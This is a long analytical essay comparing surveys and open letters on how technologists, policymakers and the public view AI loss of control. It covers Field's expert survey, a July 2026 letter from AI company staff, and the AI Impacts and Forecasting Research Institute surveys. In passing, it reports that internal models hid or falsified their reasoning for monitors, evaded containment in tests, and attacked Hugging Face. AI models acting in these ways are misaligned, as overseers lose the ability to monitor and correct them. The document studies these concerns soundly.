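Newer surveys of legislators are small. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous poll of 40 members of Ohio's legislature in March 2026. Most used AI in their work. They were unsure how to regulate it and who should do so. In a survey reported in HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, congressional aides had a clearer preference, and 57% wanted a mix of federal and state rules. Republican and Democratic aides gave almost identical answers, while President Trump was trying to block most state regulation.

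In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff suggest why such agreement may not produce laws. They surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how individual state laws on AI had passed. They found that the two parties cooperated easily while AI was new and the proposals were mild, and that disputes grew as legislators turned to stronger measures. The survey dates from late 2021 and early 2022, and only about 2% of those invited took part.

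Hatz and colleagues found a similar pattern among the local officials. Democrats and Republicans had much the same expectations of what AI would do, but differed considerably over which policies they would support.

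## Whether there is one technologists' view for others to differ from

Two of the four views depend on technologists having a common position to compare others with. Anyone who says that policymakers lack what technologists know assumes that technologists know roughly the same things, and anyone who says that the public is more afraid than experts assumes that experts have a typical level of fear. If technologists disagree widely about loss of control, the size of either gap depends on which of them a researcher asks.

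Technologists' estimates of the worst outcome differ widely. Among computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. A person's estimate of this chance is known in slang as "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts that examined the beliefs behind such estimates.

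### Tools and agents

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds were academics. The others included engineers and researchers in industry and a few safety researchers. They all rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Experts who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own were more likely to think that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this outlook "AI as controllable tool". Experts with the other outlook, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and gain control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophe. The table shows five of the statements in shortened form.

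| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop self-preservation drives | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
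| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ from the other respondents, especially on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. But their averages are all multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so they probably come from only seven people. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

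Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews, but the figures would also fit a continuous range of opinion. On the first three statements in the table, the overall averages were between 2.8 and 3.1, close to the neutral 3, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 1.3. If half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been 2. The observed spread is therefore too small for two equal camps at opposite extremes, but it could still come from two camps with milder views.

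The experts came closest to a common position on the last statement, with 77% agreeing (the abstract gives 78%). Yet 43% also thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a 1% chance of catastrophe deserves serious work and still find 50% absurd. An expert's agreement that researchers should be concerned is therefore weak evidence of how likely that expert thinks a catastrophe is. The 77% may also be too high, since people interested in safety had more reason to answer.

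### Whether the sceptics lack knowledge

Field also asked the experts how well they knew four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims. A system that books flights and one that designs bridges would both fail at their tasks if someone switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21% of the experts knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name.

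Experts who knew the concepts were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting it, which applies the deficit model to the experts themselves.

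The evidence that unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts makes experts less worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead to knowledge, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. And someone can understand an idea without knowing its name. 51% of the experts expected self-preservation drives, although most of them barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", the theory that predicts these drives.

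Field also tried to change the experts' minds by having each of them read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not reliably, and the passages had similar effects. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, and only 87 people got past this stage. Still, the results don't support the idea that a good explanation would lead experts to agree.

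A sceptic could in turn accuse the safety researchers of ignorance, because they knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the mathematics of machine learning.

Field's survey predates the events of 2026. In it, 42% agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician has since used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The belief that AGI is far away is now a much weaker reason not to worry about it, although the proof doesn't show whether people can control such a system.

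### What company staff asked for in July

Few of Field's respondents worked in industry. Staff of the frontier companies gave their own view in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to support international work on the technical means and the rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

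Some news outlets misread the AI company employees' request, as in ABC11's headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The employees had asked for a way to slow AI development, not for anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

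The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 2 August there were 1,324 of them, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Andrew Trask compared the first day's signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and the blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published his results:

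| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

Even if all 1,324 signatories worked at these three companies, they would make up only about 5% of the staff. The employee totals include salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher, and people who did not sign may have agreed with the letter or never seen it. Some may have been wary of signing, since 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day. The letter is good evidence that many senior people at rival companies worry about control, but it can't show what a typical employee thinks.

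The signatories also had very different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI employee who signed opposed any stop and looked forward to a galaxy full of superintelligences.

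The signatories could all agree to the letter because it gives no probability or date. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic people in AI safety, objected that its opening sentence says only that a good future "is not guaranteed". He thought this was a mild way to describe a dispute among experts over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. thezvi replied that the vagueness was deliberate and worth it, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures.

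Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI's endorsement was more conditional. It wrote that progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So at these two companies, at least, the letter was not a staff revolt. It also didn't commit either company to anything, since its request was addressed to the government.

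### Dissent from September to November

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

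Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that two Anthropic employees who stayed at the company publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

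In November, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

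Two dozen sources are enough to show that the debate is real, but the two companies have about 16,000 employees between them, and nobody outside knows how many of them "many" refers to. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if that hurt its own interests. The spokesperson gave the example of a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security.

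Anthropic's critics outside the company were harsher. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promises to pause on its own if necessary and had lobbied against safety bills. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

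An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too. Anthropic and the Center largely agree that AI could escape human control, and Time reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed the Center's 2023 statement on extinction. Anthropic and the Center disagree about strategy, specifically whether a company that believes AI could escape human control should be building it.

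The November signatories did not share a view of the risk either. They included Soares, who thinks superintelligence would very probably destroy humanity, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" apart from the danger of a company that mistakes its dominance for the greater good.

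### Technologists who oppose slowing down

By mid-September, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had all backed some form of coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed one, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Zuckerberg argued that every laboratory already has the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, partly because it would be liable for the harm they caused. Huang thought market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws".

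OpenAI paused some training on its own after the attack on Hugging Face, which supports part of Zuckerberg's case. But the company was already liable for harm, and that did not prevent the attack. Huang's argument applies better to products than to experiments. Customers can refuse to buy a model that misbehaves, but they have no say over one that a company is testing internally, as OpenAI was doing with the models that attacked Hugging Face.

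Others fear the effects of a slowdown more than they doubt the danger. Axios reported that American laboratories and policymakers worry about losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Around 40% of the stock market's value also depends on expectations about AI. In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. OpenAI also signed the letter, according to Willison.

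Microsoft's leaders took a position in between. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, also wanted to develop advanced AI safely but thought that Anthropic made the risks worse by treating Claude like a person.

Technologists disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is and what to do about it. They are closer to agreeing on the more modest claim that people do not yet have reliable methods for controlling systems much more capable than today's. That is enough to support the view that policymakers lack knowledge, provided that the knowledge is this claim and not an estimate of the risk. The view that the public is more afraid than experts is harder to support, because the experts in the Pew and German surveys were mostly not frontier developers. Comparing the public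 with Hubinger's team could easily show the opposite.

### Field of work, access and selection

Technologists' daily work may shape what they worry about. Field draws on the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about the behaviour of much more advanced systems. An engineer who spends her days getting an agent to finish a simple task without crashing may find it hard to imagine the agent taking over a data centre. A safety researcher whose job is to look for signs of deception is likely to find some, and so may take the risk of losing control more seriously.

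Access to unreleased models could matter more. Mills's sources say Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, which would mean that academics and company staff are partly judging different systems. Marks wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as one would expect if seeing the strongest models made people worry.

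The order in which people joined could also explain Marks's observation, at least at Anthropic. The company's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought it did not take safety seriously enough, and most of their early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. If the early ones hold many of the senior posts, senior staff would be more worried than newer colleagues even if nobody had changed their mind after joining.

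The signatures on the July letter also suggest that selection matters. Staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI can work with unreleased models, but Anthropic's employees were three times as likely to sign. Their chief executive had signed, which may have encouraged them, but a company that recruits people worried about AI will also have more employees willing to sign. Selection probably also explains much of the gap between safety researchers and other experts in Field's survey, since people who think AI is harmless seldom choose to work on making it safe.

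This makes counting worried safety researchers a poor way to find out what the evidence would lead a neutral person to believe. It does not make worried people wrong. Doctors who specialise in infectious diseases probably worried about epidemics before they trained, and they still know more about epidemics than other doctors do.

### Exaggerating danger and playing it down

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for publicity and of playing it down for profit. Both accusations are plausible, because the companies have a motive to do either.

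A company that warns that its model is dangerously powerful is also claiming that the model is powerful, which appeals to investors. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a main advantage. Public alarm could also lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. But if the warnings were only marketing, staff would probably be less worried in private than their employers are in public. Mills's sources suggest that staff are more worried, though worried staff are probably more likely to talk to reporters about safety. Coxon also gave up his job to make his point, which he would be unlikely to do just to promote his former employer.

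The case that companies play down the danger also rests largely on what staff say. Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Nolan reported that executives at both companies have claimed that more powerful models also tend to follow their users' intentions better. Nolan also reported that OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, little more than a month after disclosing the attack. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained in 2024 that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Altman, however, has said publicly that progress should be slower than it could be, and that safety measures are worth their considerable cost.

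Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence for either accusation, because companies have to disclose serious risks before they sell shares and may be sued if they leave one out.

The two accusations are also compatible. A company gains when people believe its models are extremely capable and loses when they believe it cannot control them, so commercial interest should lead it to exaggerate what its models can do and understate how badly it controls them. Statements that go against this interest deserve the most weight. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is one, since it seems unlikely to help the company sell anything.

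Opponents of a slowdown have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, and Meta would find it harder to catch up if everyone slowed down. Technologists without a share in any AI company are easier to trust on this subject, but they usually have not seen the strongest models.

### A survey that could separate the causes

Nobody has asked a random sample of frontier company staff about loss of control. Field's survey and the much larger one by University College London reached mainly academics, and open letters and press interviews include only people who chose to take part. A better survey would draw random samples of company, academic and safety researchers and ask them the same questions. About 400 answers from each group would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, compared with nearly 40 for a group of seven, like Field's safety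 researchers.

It would also need to survey the same people every year, because a single round could not separate selection from experience. Suppose that safety researchers at companies are twice as worried as academics. If they were already that worried before they took the job, selection is the likely cause. If their worry grew after they began working with unreleased models, and the worry of colleagues without access did not change, access is the better explanation. If people who leave become more worried once they have sold their shares, commercial interest was probably affecting their judgment.

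The main obstacle to surveying AI companies' employees is that the companies control the staff lists and have reasons to dislike the results. Employees would also need a guarantee that their managers could not identify them. According to Huamani, Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Evaluators with that access could run the survey without relying on managers to choose who answers.

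## Whether the surveys measure the same thing

Part of the apparent gap between the groups may arise because the surveys asked different questions and chose their respondents differently. IST's security practitioners gave a median chance of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. In the University College London survey, 4% of researchers named alignment and control as their greatest worry. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The first figure is an estimate of probability, the second is the share of researchers who ranked control above their other worries, and the third is a measure of what people want the government to do. People with the same views could have produced all three results, so the figures don't show that the public cares about control far more than officials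 do, or that researchers hardly care about it.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, runs the best-known surveys of machine-learning researchers. Nolan reported that the typical respondent in the 2022 round gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI.

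The second figure should not be higher than the first, because extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The probable explanation is that different people answered the two questions. People often choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the medians lay close to the boundary between those two answers, so a slightly more worried group would have been enough to double the result. Mentioning a cause may also make an outcome easier to imagine. In either case, the 10% is not an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of AI, because the question gave researchers no way to report that they expected only a temporary loss.

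In October 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey with nearly the same questions and 2,778 researchers (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer to the extinction question was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large probabilities. Both figures are correct, but citing the mean can make researchers look three times as worried.

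The 2023 survey also shows how much wording can matter. The researchers' collective forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but it took until 2116 to reach a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated. Machines that do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year difference probably comes from the wording.

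Critics have objected to who answers these surveys and who runs them. Only about 17% of those invited answered in 2022, and people worried about AI had more reason to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the organisation behind the series focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes a critic who links the surveys to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible and has many members who worry about extinction from AI. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, conceded that this criticism was "probably hard to head off", but said she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against extinction risk from AI. The organisers' beliefs matter only if they affect who replies or make the questions leading. The low response rate is a more serious problem, and it affects the University College London survey at least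 as much.

In October 2025, Grace defended the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and wrote that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon". They had not appeared on the organisation's blog by May 2026, so the 2023 answers are still the latest and are now mainly of historical interest.

### Experts, forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped IST with its survey, compares experts and the public with superforecasters, people who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. In early work, it also tested how a question's format affects the answer. Members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The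 median fell to 1 in 15 million.

The second answer is about 750,000 times smaller than the first. The examples may have lowered it, and a percentage scale may have raised the first, since few people think to write 0.00001%. Neither figure reliably measures what the public believes. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it was a personal opinion rather than a test result.

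Some disagreements are too large for wording to explain. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The worried participants, all experts on the subject, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. For a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' figure was about eight times higher than for existential catastrophe, but still far below the worried group's.

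The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys on what AI will do and how it will affect society. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This seems to be only limited evidence that technologists and policymakers agree, because LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes the policy members as research staff at think tanks, who may know much more about AI than a legislator does.

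The newest results on catastrophe come from a survey wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

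The public thought a disaster was about half as likely as experts did, which is the opposite of what the second view would predict. One reason may be that the public expects less of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, in the previous wave, the typical expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 2037. Someone who thinks AI will remain limited has less reason to expect it to bring down a power grid. Experts in the German study of 71 scenarios also expected more of AI than the public did.

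The threshold of 50 deaths is low, though, and the event need not involve a loss of control. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability at 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and at 1% and 2% if progress is slow. The institute's summary has no corresponding figure for the public, and none of its questions was about control.

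Even professional forecasters can have trouble with wording. In an earlier wave, panellists predicted what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities of each outcome. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still answer 70%, because she expects the other 30% of panellists to judge it differently. After titotal pointed this out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute corrected the description but maintained that its main findings stood.

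### The MIT survey of 272 experts

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland obtained much higher estimates for a much shorter period. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), they surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw the others' answers and reasons and could revise their own. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions.

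In Saeri and colleagues' survey of experts, the risk closest to active loss of control was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from it at about 17%, or 9% if companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts to reduce it. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues attribute part of this difference to how catastrophe was defined, because one of the tournaments set the threshold at 800 million deaths and their survey set it at a million. Their survey also counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion or a global loss of privacy as a catastrophe, even without any deaths.

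The format probably raised the estimates further. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. Even with precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, which suggests that many participants were reluctant to give catastrophe no points. The published figures are means, so the 17% is better compared with AI Impacts' mean of 16.2% than with its median of 5%, although the two surveys asked about very different events.

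The results also depend on who took part. Participants in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* estimated only the risks they claimed to know about, and Saeri and colleagues accept that people may be especially worried about their own subject. The paper mentions policymakers from national governments among the experts, but only 12 of those who named their type of employer worked in government, and nine worked at frontier AI companies. Many of the paper's co-authors took part in the survey, and the co-authors include Tkeshelashvili, Chin and Casper, who have all published work on loss of control. Surveys of experts on AI risk draw on a fairly small group of people, so agreement between these surveys is weaker evidence than it seems.

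Participants also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%, which fits its high severity rating. Overreliance on AI, which is where passive loss of control begins, ranked eighth on this list but 20th by severity. Passive loss of control therefore looks like a moderately important problem or a minor one, depending on the question.

### The same words, different people

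Kestin and Soares provide the clearest evidence of how much a survey's results can depend on who is sampled. In March 2026, they asked people who had come to hear Soares talk at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers. They also told respondents to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers, but most of the difference probably comes from who attends such a talk.

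They also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the exact wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed. In earlier surveys with the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed. This 53-point spread is larger than the 31-point gap between experts and the public over jobs in Pew's surveys. Some of the spread may reflect the passage of time, but that can't explain why the students, surveyed in 2024, agreed less than the voters, surveyed in 2023.

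People also give different answers when asked about a danger directly than when they have to think of one themselves. In surveys described by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when naming threats to human existence in their own words. When Quinnipiac asked Americans directly in 2026, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Events since the earlier surveys may explain some of this tenfold difference, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

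Questions about policy have a similar weakness. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults, who first read long descriptions of advanced AI. Two-thirds (66%) thought that AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. But between 61% and 66% said the same of each of the six risks listed, so the figure may reflect general unease more than a view about control. Among people who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

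### The surveys side by side

The table sorts questions from the main surveys into four kinds: probability (how likely people think an event is), worry (how much it troubles them), priority (how they rank it against other dangers) and policy (what they want someone to do). Questions in quotation marks are in their original wording, and the rest are paraphrased.

| Kind | Who answered, and when | How they were found | Question | Answer |
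|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Authors at six publication venues who replied | "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5% |
| Probability | 111 US security practitioners, April–July 2026 | Professional networks and referrals | AI operating outside human control within ten years | Median 33% |
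| Probability | AI experts, superforecasters and the public, May–June 2026 | Standing panel | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | Medians 62%, 70% and 35% |
| Probability | AI risk experts, September–November 2025 | Invitations, referrals and volunteers | Catastrophe by 2030 from AI pursuing its own goals | Mean about 17% |
| Worry | 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults, August–October 2024 | Conference authors and presenters; random home addresses | Concern about AI eliminating jobs | 25% and 56% highly worried |
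| Worry | 119 AI researchers and 1,100 members of the German public, published 2024 | Academic contacts and referrals; public survey | Personal risk from 71 developments, from −100 to +100 | Averages 19.3 and 34.7 |
| Worry | US adults, September 2026 | National poll | Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Priority | 3,718 AI researchers, June–July 2024 | Random sample of paper authors, of whom few replied | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 4% alignment and control, 3% existential risk |
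| Priority | US adults, September 2026 | National poll | Greater worry: people using AI to harm humanity, or AI agents doing so | 52% people, 33% agents |
| Policy | 1,001 US voters, July 2023 | National poll | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" | 70% agreed |
| Policy | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | National poll | Importance of government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
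| Policy | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Online panels and text messages | Slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI | Nearly 75% in favour |

### One person, four answers

One person could hold consistent views and still give survey answers that seem to come from different camps. For example, an analyst at a defence ministry might put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33%, and the chance of extinction below 1%. She might also name misuse as her greatest worry and want the government to guarantee human control.

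Most of her 33% is for small events. She gives 30 percentage points to an AI system that escapes but that people stop within weeks, 2.5 points to one that does lasting damage but leaves most people alive, and half a point to extinction. She names misuse because she is almost certain that criminals will use AI for fraud and hacking every year. Few people decide what worries them by calculating expected deaths. Someone who did would multiply half a percent by eight billion people, get 40 million, and might name extinction instead. She wants a guarantee of human control because one chance in three seems high to her, and no pollster has told her what people would have to give up to get it.

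Each of her answers could support a different story. Her 33% suggests an official who sees the danger, her choice of misuse suggests ordinary worries, and her wish for a guarantee matches the public's. If one pollster published her estimate for control as the view of officials and another published her estimate for extinction as the view of experts, readers would see a gap of more than 32 points between two groups, even though one person held both views at the same time.

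### What survives a like-for-like comparison

In only a few of these surveys did researchers ask two groups the same question at about the same time. In those, the public is gloomier than experts about AI in general and jobs in particular, but experts expect faster progress and think an AI-driven disaster is more likely. This suggests that the public worries more because it expects to gain less from AI and bear more of the downsides, not because it thinks disaster is more likely. Pew's finding that the two groups share some worries, such as bias, still holds when only these surveys are counted.

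No comparison of this quality covers how likely people think loss of control is. IST's 33% and AI Impacts' 5% or 10% concern different events and periods and were collected almost three years apart, so the difference between them does not show that officials are more worried than researchers. The paired surveys did not include policymakers.

### A survey that could settle the rest

A better survey would put identical questions to random samples of technologists, policymakers and the public in the same month. It would describe specific events and avoid the phrase "loss of control", which people understand differently. For example, it could ask how likely it is that within ten years an AI system will act against its operators' instructions and continue for a week despite their attempts to stop it. A second question could ask about a system that nobody ever brings back under control, and a third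 about a public service in which no official can still check or overrule an AI system's decisions. The survey would also need a separate question about human extinction.

A randomly chosen half of each group should answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X", so that researchers could measure the effect of the format. Everyone should name their greatest worry before seeing any list of dangers. The policy questions should mention a drawback, such as a five-year delay to new medicines.

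Policymakers would be the hardest group to reach. The US Congress has only 535 members, so about 224 answers from a random sample would give a margin of error of five percentage points, but members seldom fill in questionnaires themselves. Aides would be easier to survey, but researchers would have to report their answers separately, because an aide who follows AI may know far more about it than the member they work for.

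The answers could show whether the groups disagree or were responding to different wording. If officials gave 33% for a week-long escape and 3% for a permanent one, and researchers gave similar figures, most of the apparent gap between IST's respondents and AI Impacts' would have come from different definitions. If officials still gave 33% for a permanent escape and researchers gave 5%, the two groups would disagree about the danger itself.

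## Whether information and incidents change minds

If a better survey found real disagreement about loss of control, beyond differences in wording, the effect of information and incidents would depend on why people disagree. Explanations and visible incidents should bring views closer together if people disagree because some of them lack information. When the disagreement comes from values, interests or distrust of the speaker, the same explanations may change nothing or push the groups further apart. An event that made everybody more worried by the same amount would leave the gap between groups unchanged.

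### The deficit model and its critics

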